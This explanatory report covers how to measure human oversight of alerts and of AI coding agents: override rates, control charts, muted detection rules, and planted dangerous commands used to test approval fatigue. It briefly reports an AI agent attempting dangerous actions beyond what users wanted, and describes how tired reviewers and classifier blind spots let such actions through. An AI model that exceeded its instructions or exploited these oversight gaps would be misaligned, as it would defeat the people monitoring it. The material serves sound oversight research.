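People use "override rate" loosely for several measures, which need different denominators.

| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Warnings that people went ahead despite | All warnings shown |
| Uninvestigated rate | Alerts that nobody looked into | All alerts raised |
| Reversal rate | Blocks that an overseer lifted on appeal | All appeals and, separately, all blocks |

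The choice of denominator can greatly change an override rate. Suppose a control blocks 1,000 actions, developers appeal 50 of the blocks, and overseers reverse 40. The overseers have reversed 80% of the appealed blocks but only 4% of all blocks. Neither figure measures how often the control is wrong, because developers mostly appeal the blocks they expect overseers to reverse, and nobody has checked the other 950.

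The uninvestigated rate depends on what counts as investigating an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, defines it as the share of alerts on which the analyst reaches no decision. By that definition, an analyst who selects 500 alerts and closes them all with one click has investigated every one. It is safer to count an alert as uninvestigated if the analyst closed it without opening it or looking anything up.

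AI systems that triage alerts need the same test. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five ways of using language models for this work and examines 602 cases in which a model wrongly dismissed a real attack. In 211 of them (35%), the model had retrieved no records. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches came back empty, treating a failed search as evidence that nothing had happened. Logs should also record what evidence the model or analyst retrieved, because an entry that said only "investigated and closed" would hide this problem.

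Logs can also undercount overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) studied a sample of 382 drug warnings from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. According to the software's log, physicians had heeded 182 of them. But patients' records showed that physicians had often deleted the prescription that set off the warning and then entered the same one again within 48 hours. With those cases included, physicians had overridden 355 of the 382 warnings, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as heeded. A developer could similarly cancel a command in a coding agent and then run it in another window.

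### Why the same rate can mean opposite things

A high override rate may mean that people are ignoring good warnings, or that most of the warnings are wrong. The best evidence for distinguishing the two comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Researchers can use the patient's record to judge whether each override made sense.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 such studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In one outpatient study included in the review, doctors overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy warnings and 78.0% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the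 kidney overrides. If the judged cases were typical, every 1,000 allergy warnings led to about 62 inappropriate overrides, and every 1,000 kidney warnings to about 686.

A low override rate does not guarantee good decisions either. In an intensive-care study in the same review, doctors overrode only 2.3% of warnings about drugs that are risky for older patients, but reviewers judged 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. That is about 20 wrong overrides per 1,000 warnings, far fewer than for the outpatient kidney warnings. An investigator needs both the override rate and the share of overrides that were wrong, because multiplying them gives the share of all warnings that people wrongly overrode.

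Even a high share of appropriate responses can hide poor responses to the warnings that matter. In the Seoul study, reviewers judged 92.4% of physicians' responses appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 warnings were relevant to the patient, and physicians wrongly overrode 15 of those, more than half. The overall share was high because most warnings were irrelevant and physicians handled those well. Park and colleagues chose types of warning that physicians often override, so the hospital's warnings as a whole may have been relevant more often.

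### Having reviewers judge a sample

These studies suggest a method that any organisation can copy, in which independent reviewers judge a random sample of overrides. The reviewers should write down their criteria before they see any cases. For each case, they should see the information that the overseer had at the time and, if possible, not the outcome. A reviewer who knows that a command deleted a database will find it hard to call the approval reasonable. The sample should also include some warnings that people heeded, because obeying a control that is usually wrong can waste effort or cause harm.

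A modest sample of overrides gives only a rough estimate of the share that were inappropriate. If reviewers judge 100 overrides and find 20 inappropriate, the true share probably lies between 13% and 29%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a control that is mostly wrong from one that people are wrongly ignoring, but too wide to show a small change from one quarter to the next.

Reviewers should also check whether people did what they said they would do when they overrode an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings at primary care practices in the Boston area. They came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, on a system already tuned to reduce false alarms. The study's reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of those, the prescriber had given "will monitor as recommended"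 as the reason, but the patients' records showed that only 43 had received the monitoring. About two-thirds of these overrides therefore went ahead without the safeguard that was supposed to justify them.

Two reviewers should judge at least some of the same cases, to show whether the criteria are clear. Researchers usually measure the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If they agree in a share *a* of cases and would agree in a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). In the review by Poly and colleagues, the studies that reported kappa had values from 0.79 to 0.97. In the Seoul study, kappa was only 0.47 for whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well.

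Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. If two reviewers each call 92% of responses appropriate, they will agree about 85% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 then means they agree in about 89% of cases. But most of that agreement is on easy cases. Investigators most want to settle the hard cases, where a reviewer suspects a mistake, and a low kappa is a sign that the criteria for those cases need work.

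The reviewers' own standard can also slip over the years, much as Vaughan found with NASA's engineers. To guard against this, an investigator can mix some overrides from two years ago with recent ones, remove the dates, and have the same people judge them all. If reviewers find 10% of the old overrides inappropriate and 25% of the new ones, decisions have probably got worse. If they find 10% in both groups while the override rate has doubled, the control is probably raising more false alarms than it used to, and the company should fix it.

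### How security analysts handle their alerts

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch an organisation's networks and decide which alerts to pursue. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts received between 2018 and 2022 by a nine-member SOC that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected with a successful attack.

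Even at 24,000 alerts a day, nine people working eight hours each would have about 11 seconds per alert. No team can investigate alerts that quickly, and this one had an automatic system to handle some of them. Most SOCs will therefore have a very high dismissal rate, even if their analysts are careful.

Detectors raise so many false alerts partly because harmless events far outnumber attacks. Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, of which 100 belong to an attack. If it catches 99 of those and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless events, it will raise about 1,100 alerts a day, and 91% of them will be false. Overlooking this imbalance is called the base-rate fallacy. According to the 2026 survey, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed how it limits intrusion detection.

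Many alerts that analysts call false are technically correct. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected something the organisation had decided to allow, such as outdated Java on an old machine. Yang and colleagues attributed at least 27% of their alerts to failed attacks and 49% to benign triggers.

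An analyst may dismiss a benign trigger, such as an alert about outdated software, because the company has approved the old version. That dismissal is correct only while the approval lasts. An investigator can check a sample of these dismissals against the exceptions in force in the register. Any dismissal without a match is either a mistake or relies on an unrecorded exception.

Alahmadi and colleagues also give an example of an ignored alert. In 2013 attackers broke into the US retailer Target and stole customers' credit card data. The company's new detection tool caught the malware, and its security team in Bangalore alerted Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The researchers note that frequent false alarms can make people distrust and ignore a system, and that some security operations centers judge analysts by how many cases they close.

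It is harder to show that false alarms make people miss attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is one of the few direct tests. Its 52 volunteers, many of them computing students, sorted simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
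|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The participants who saw more false alarms worked more slowly and escalated more harmless events, but they did not differ significantly in how many attacks they caught. If anything, they were too cautious, which is the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. However, each session lasted about an hour, and fatigue may take months to set in. Participants in the 86% group also saw only seven real attacks each, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected in an experiment this small.

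Experienced analysts often judge alarms correctly without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) 30 minutes to judge six past alarms from their own network. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. Eleven analysts correctly judged that an alarm set off by developers' permitted traffic was harmless, but only one could explain why. Two of the six alarms were real threats, and analysts misjudged or skipped these in 5 of 24 decisions. This is one small study of analysts working under time pressure, but it suggests that reviewers should judge a dismissal from the original records and not from the analyst's note.

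### Overload and habit

Two processes could produce fatigue, and they call for different remedies. People may receive too many warnings at once to tell the useful ones from the rest, in which case fewer warnings would help. Or they may gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, in which case changing how it looks might help.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. The warnings included reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.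 The researchers also followed six new reminders over time and found no steady decline in acceptance.

These results favour overload over habit, but they come from only six reminders, and the researchers cite an earlier study that did find a decline. In that study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. That is roughly 0.4 percentage points a week, which is almost impossible to notice from one week to the next.

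### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose a company's developers handle 200 warnings a week and override about 8 of them (4%) during a starting period that reviewers have checked. The weekly count will vary even if nobody's behaviour changes. A control chart, which factories use to track defects, gives a limit that the count is unlikely to pass by chance.

The standard error measures how much a weekly rate typically varies by chance. For a baseline rate p and n decisions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.04 × 0.96/200), or about 1.39 percentage points. The usual limit is three standard errors above the baseline, which comes to 4% + 4.16%, or about 8.2%. A week with 16 overrides (8.0%) is within the limit, and a week with 17 (8.5%) is a signal to investigate. If the true rate stays at 4%, chance will produce a week with 17 or more overrides about once in 330 weeks.

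The baseline can be estimated from early data or set to a known value. NCSS's *P Charts*, a guide to statistical software, describes estimating the normal rate from a first series of samples and then calculating the limits from that rate. The software described in *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* also lets the user enter a known baseline.

A control chart tests each week's count separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from week to week. The user first picks a rate worth detecting, say 6%, or 12 overrides a week, and then takes the midpoint between 12 and the normal 8, which is 10. Each week the user subtracts 10 from the number of overrides, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. With these numbers, a total of 12 is a reasonable threshold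 for investigating.

| Week | Overrides | Minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | +2 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | +5 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | +1 | 11 |
| 6 | 14 | +4 | 15 |

No single week in the table reaches 17 overrides, so the control chart would show nothing unusual, but the CUSUM passes 12 in week 6. If the true rate jumped from 4% to 6% and stayed there, the control chart would take about 11 weeks on average to signal the change, and the CUSUM about 6. The CUSUM would also give fewer false alarms.

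### How a moving baseline hides the rise

Erosion is more likely to be gradual than sudden. Suppose the override rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, a quarter as fast as the decline in the clinical-trial alerts. With the baseline fixed at 4%, the expected rate passes the control chart's limit in week 42, when developers are overriding about 8.2% of warnings.

The first signal will usually come sooner, because one unusually high week is enough to trigger it. There is about an even chance of a signal by week 20. The CUSUM tends to signal even earlier, and its total would pass 12 in week 21 even if every week exactly matched the expected rate.

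Now suppose that the company keeps the chart up to date by recalculating the baseline every week from the previous 12 weeks. The current expected rate is then always only 0.65 percentage points above the baseline average. The limit is more than 4 points above that average, so the expected rate never reaches it.

| Week | Expected override rate | Limit with fixed baseline | Average of previous 12 weeks | Limit with moving baseline |
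|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0% | 8.2% | 5.35% | 10.1% |
| 42 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 7.55% | 13.2% |
| 60 | 10.0% | 8.2% | 9.35% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 14.0% | 8.2% | 13.35% | 20.6% |

After 100 weeks, developers are overriding three and a half times as many warnings as at the start, and the chart still looks normal. The expected rate would never cross the moving limit, even if it climbed to 100%. Random variation would put a week over the limit once or twice in every 100 weeks, but the next week would almost certainly be back under it, so a manager could reasonably dismiss the signal as noise.

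Switching to a CUSUM does not solve the problem if it uses the same moving average. Each week's overrides are expected to exceed that average by 1.3, and this CUSUM ignores the first 2 above it, so its total does not tend to grow. NASA's O-ring reviews also compared new results with a baseline that moved.

A company that switches to a control that gives fewer false alarms needs a new baseline, because the old one of 4% no longer describes normal behaviour. It should take the new figure from a period that reviewers have checked, and keep the old baseline on the chart.

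### Breaking the rate down

The limits on a control chart also assume that every item in a sample has the same chance of failing, as SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* explains. A company that combines several controls on one chart violates this assumption, and a change in the mix of controls can then look like a change in behaviour.

Suppose developers override 2% of warnings from one control and 10% from another. If the first control produces 150 warnings in a week and the second produces 50, the overall override rate is 4%. If each produces 100 the next week, the overall rate rises to 6%, although nobody is behaving differently. Separate charts for each control would show that neither rate had changed.

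Override rates can also differ widely between teams even when the overall rate is steady. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how their bodies process common painkillers. The annual override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, but emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts, family and internal medicine 52%, and rheumatology 57%.

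Staff overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken this kind of painkiller before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, when the patient had not. Rheumatologists may simply see more patients who have taken these drugs for years, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are careless. An investigator should compare teams by how they handle similar cases.

Differences in override rates between people also need careful interpretation. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analyses 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64%, compared with 61% for fellows and 56% for senior faculty, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition and other factors. With so many alerts, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures alone cannot show whether residents paid less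 attention or were carrying out decisions that senior doctors had already made.

When there are few alerts, chance is often the best explanation for a high override rate. Suppose 20 developers each decide on 10 warnings a week, and all of them have the same 4% chance of overriding any warning. Each week there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will override two or more, a rate of at least 20%. A manager who spoke to the developer with the highest rate each week would usually be talking to someone who had done nothing unusual. The painkiller study has the same problem in its smallest groups. Acute-care staff overrode 3 of 29 alerts, or 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%.

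Collecting data over a longer period helps, and so does grouping weeks by what was going on at the time. Suppose developers override 8% of warnings in the week before each product release, twice the usual rate. A typical pre-release week would have 16 overrides, just within the control chart's limit, so it would not stand out. But five such weeks would have 80 overrides, while the baseline predicts 40, with a standard error of about 6. That difference leaves little doubt that people override more warnings before a deadline, and the company can then have reviewers judge a sample of overrides from those weeks.

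### Lowering the rate by muting the alarm

A team under pressure to reduce its override rate can do so without making better decisions. Suppose a control raises 1,000 warnings a month and developers override 400 of them. One noisy rule produces 360 of the warnings, and developers override 350 of those. If the team switches that rule off, 640 warnings and 50 overrides remain, and the override rate falls from 40% to less than 8%. This may be a real improvement if the rule was nearly always wrong. But it also removes the 10 warnings that developers heeded, and the new rate doesn't show whether those mattered.

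Security teams regularly narrow their own detection rules, usually for good reasons. When a rule gives too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes it ignore a particular program or folder. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks, and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. It estimates that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years later. These counts come from an automatic test. One of the researchers checked a sample of the flagged changes by hand and found that about 83% were real exclusions.

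Maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when the rule it applied to was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack. The researchers suggest this is because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert. An exclusion stops the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion.

One rule, for example, looks for programs that load a Windows component used for managing backup copies, as ransomware often does just before it encrypts a victim's files. Maintainers gave the rule 27 exclusions. Of these, 24 are still in force, and someone replaced the other three with slightly different versions. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the "Program Files" folder and told users in a comment to replace this with the specific programs they needed. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

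Of the exclusions that name a file or folder, 64.1% would let an attacker without special privileges avoid the alert just by choosing the right file name. The researchers did not look for attacks that had used these gaps.

A company can redesign a noisy rule instead of muting it. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that better-designed rules reduced the workload at a security operations center while keeping its coverage of attacks. For example, rules caused less unnecessary work if they distinguished successful attacks from failed ones or limited repeated alerts about the same thing. To check that a redesign isn't just muting, a company can run the old and new versions of the rule on the same past data, including known attacks, and see what the new version misses.

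To make muting visible, the company should report the number of warnings next to the override rate. The system can also keep logging the events that a muted rule would have flagged, without showing warnings, so that reviewers can examine a sample.

An unusually low rate deserves attention too. With 200 decisions a week and a 4% baseline, a week with no overrides should happen by chance only about once in 3,500 weeks. An ordinary control chart cannot flag such a week, because its lower limit, three standard errors below 4%, is less than zero.

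An exclusion works as an exception, so it belongs in the register. When there are too many to review at once, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. In the Sigma collection, 657 of the 5,336 excluded files and folders meet both criteria.

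## Testing whether human reviewers still catch dangerous actions

A company cannot tell from its approval log whether its reviewers have approval fatigue, because nearly all commands are safe, and a careless approval of a safe command leaves the same entry as a careful one.

Suppose two developers each answer 10,000 permission prompts, 10 of which are for dangerous commands. Each refuses 300, mostly because they would rather do the job another way, so both approve 97%. The first developer refuses 8 of the dangerous commands, and the second refuses only 1. Having independent reviewers judge a random sample of the prompts would do little to reveal this difference, because a sample of 500 has a 60% chance of containing no dangerous commands.

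The company can insert dangerous commands of its own into a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches them. The catch rate is the share of these planted tests that reviewers stop. The company knows exactly how many tests it planted, whereas it can only guess how many real dangers the log contains.

### How often developers say yes

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported 97%, which means the share refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of prompts may have changed as more people wrote allow-rules. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

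Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts a task, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through individual prompts. This is plausible, but a plan contains much more to disagree with, and a user may reject one only because they prefer a different design. Careful users would also refuse just 3% of commands if the other 97% were fine.

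Approval fatigue may still be part of the explanation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers who come to trust a system's output may also stop forming their own view of the task and, over time, lose the skills needed to spot a mistake.

Careless approvals can also mislead the people who train AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers often use approval as a sign that an agent did well. They argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for writing confident, skimmable summaries, but they do not measure how often this happens.

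### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest planted test to date of people who review an agent's commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

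The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
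| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. This overlap makes the testers much less useful as a second check behind the classifier, where they would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have caught fewer commands from the start. A cleaner comparison would include only testers who answered at least 50 prompts and randomize whether each one saw the dangerous command early or late. The experiment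 also measured fatigue only within a single session, whereas erosion usually takes months.

Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a deleted database, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people try harder. The sample was large enough that chance adds little uncertainty, with a plausible range of only about 12% to 16%.

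Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, and a set of clearly dangerous commands may have favored the classifier. In March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude tried to take a dangerous action beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Some of those cases were included because an Anthropic employee had refused the action, so people do catch dangerous commands in their own work. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

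Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

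A company's own developers might catch much more or even less than 13.6% of dangerous commands, depending on their work and how many prompts they see. But the experiment shows that people can approve most of the obviously dangerous commands they review, so a company that relies on permission prompts has good reason to run its own test.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted tests for years. Security officers who X-ray luggage almost never see a real bomb, so they get little practice and no feedback. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows the officer whether each response was right. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

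A high score on these tests means less if the fake threats look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of the projected images. The officers judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, were in places where no terrorist would put them.

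Officers at the airport caught 88% of the projected threats, but the researchers think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. If officers caught all the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones ((0.88 − 0.34)/0.66 ≈ 0.82). The unrealistic images could therefore have inflated the score by roughly 6 percentage points.

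Real threats may be harder to spot than even the realistic images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, while officers at the European airport missed 12% of projected images. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure the error in projected-image scores, but it is a reason not to treat a score on planted tests as the catch rate for real threats.

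The scores are more reliable for comparisons. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that officers who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test. A company that keeps the difficulty of its planted tests constant can use them to see whether its reviewers are getting worse, even if it cannot say exactly how many real dangers they would stop.

### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

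Airport officers and developers both look for something that rarely appears, and people are bad at this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Those figures come from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which draws on millions of searches.

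Experts have the same problem. *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test at an urban hospital, where researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal breast-screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, in which half the cases had cancer. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the comparison suggests that around half of the misses may have happened because cancer is rare, rather than because the image was poor or the radiologist was careless.

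Reviewers could get worse at catching dangerous actions either by losing the ability to tell them from safe ones, or by keeping that ability but demanding more evidence before saying that something is wrong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, people became much readier to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

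Researchers measure how well a reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones with d′, calculated as z(H) − z(F). H is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer stops, F is the share of safe cases that the reviewer wrongly stops, and z converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. If a developer refuses 80% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If the developer then becomes more reluctant to refuse anything and refuses only 1% of safe commands, they would stop just 56% of dangerous ones at the same d′, even though they can still tell the two apart as well as before.

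A reviewer who refused every command would catch every planted test but would be useless, so a company should report how many safe commands its reviewers refuse as well as how many planted tests they catch. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused safe commands, so its published results don't reveal whether they failed to recognise the dangerous ones or had become too ready to approve.

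*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering attention rather than a shift in judgement. The cause matters for the remedy, since breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders but do less for one who has learned to expect no dangerous actions.

Planted tests may help solve the problem as well as measure it, because they make dangers less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which volunteers searched for a letter among similar shapes. In the last one, planted targets raised the share of other targets that volunteers found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Nearly all the benefit was for the kind of target planted most often, for which detection rose from 70.5%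 to 78.9%. The small rise for the other kind could have been chance.

Companies probably cannot expect the same improvement, and for most of them planted tests are mainly a way to measure how well reviewers perform. The first of these experiments added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary trials, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. A company that plants one dangerous command among every 500 prompts would barely change how rare dangers seem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen each case.

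### How many planted tests are enough

Suppose a company tested its reviewers when they were fresh and they caught 80% of planted tests. It now wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen to 60%. The company is willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it has happened. The number of tests it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

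The values 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 29 tests, the company should investigate if reviewers miss 10 or more. Reviewers will miss that many only about 5% of the time if they still catch 80% of dangerous actions, but about 79% of the time if they now catch 60%.

Smaller falls take many more tests to detect.

| Catch rate has fallen from 80% to | Planted tests needed |
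|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | 419 |

A team of 20 developers who each get two planted tests a month will produce 40 results a month, more than the 29 needed to detect a fall in the catch rate to 60%. One developer would need more than a year to produce 29 results. Most companies can therefore test a team but not an individual developer, and a manager who disciplines a developer for missing two tests in a row is acting on very little data. Companies should also spread the tests across the team, because 29 results from three developers provide little evidence about the other 17.

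A company that repeats the test every month will get false alarms. Even if reviewers still catch 80%, there is about a 45% chance that they will miss 10 or more of the 29 tests in at least one month of the year. A second batch of tests is an easy way to check an alarm before doing anything drastic. The company should also keep comparing results with the original 80%, because comparing each month with the last would hide a slow decline, just as it does with override rates.

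A company should plant some tests early in the day and some late, and record how many prompts the reviewer had already answered before each one. If it planted them all in the first ten minutes, it would miss a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers.

### Choosing and running the tests

Reid and colleagues suggest three sources for planted tests: invented failures, outputs the company already knows are bad, and replays of past near misses. The right answer to an invented case is known in advance, but for real cases they recommend that experts first judge each one with plenty of time and information. The company can then compare the experts' judgement with what reviewers do under their normal workload.

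A good test uses actions that careful people would judge the same way. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 agent actions. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one 87. Real developers also differ in how much risk they accept. If a developer approves a command that half of their colleagues would have approved too, it is hard to call that a lapse in attention.

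The company should also plant some commands that look alarming but are harmless, to find out how many safe commands reviewers refuse. One action in Turan's collection deletes a folder of downloaded software packages, which does no harm because a developer can download them again. Developers who refuse both this command and one that deletes a live database may be reacting to the word "delete" without reading the rest.

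A missed test must never cause the harm it imitates, so Anthropic's method of changing only the text of the prompt is a good one to copy. The company running the tests should also mark them in its logs. Otherwise they will distort its approval and override rates, and an investigator might later mistake one for a real incident.

### When more prompts make review worse

If each prompt makes the reviewer a little more tired, then asking for approval more often could let more dangerous actions through. Turan explores this idea with a simulation. In the model, a program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action, r, depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

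r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

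A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run without asking, or if the guard escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger. Escalating more actions makes the first failure less common but the second more common, so the safest policy is somewhere between escalating nothing and escalating everything. Turan ran the model on the 125 actions and got these results.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
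|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says repeatedly that this is a simulation, not a study of real people. Safety peaks because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire with each review, and nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. Turan also chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas almost every action in ordinary use is harmless. For these reasons, a company should not adopt 64% as a target.

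Anthropic's results suggest that Turan's model overestimates how many dangerous actions people catch. The model's reviewer catches all of them at first and never less than 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 17% early on and 5% after 50 prompts. The testers' decline does support the model's main assumption, at least within a single session.

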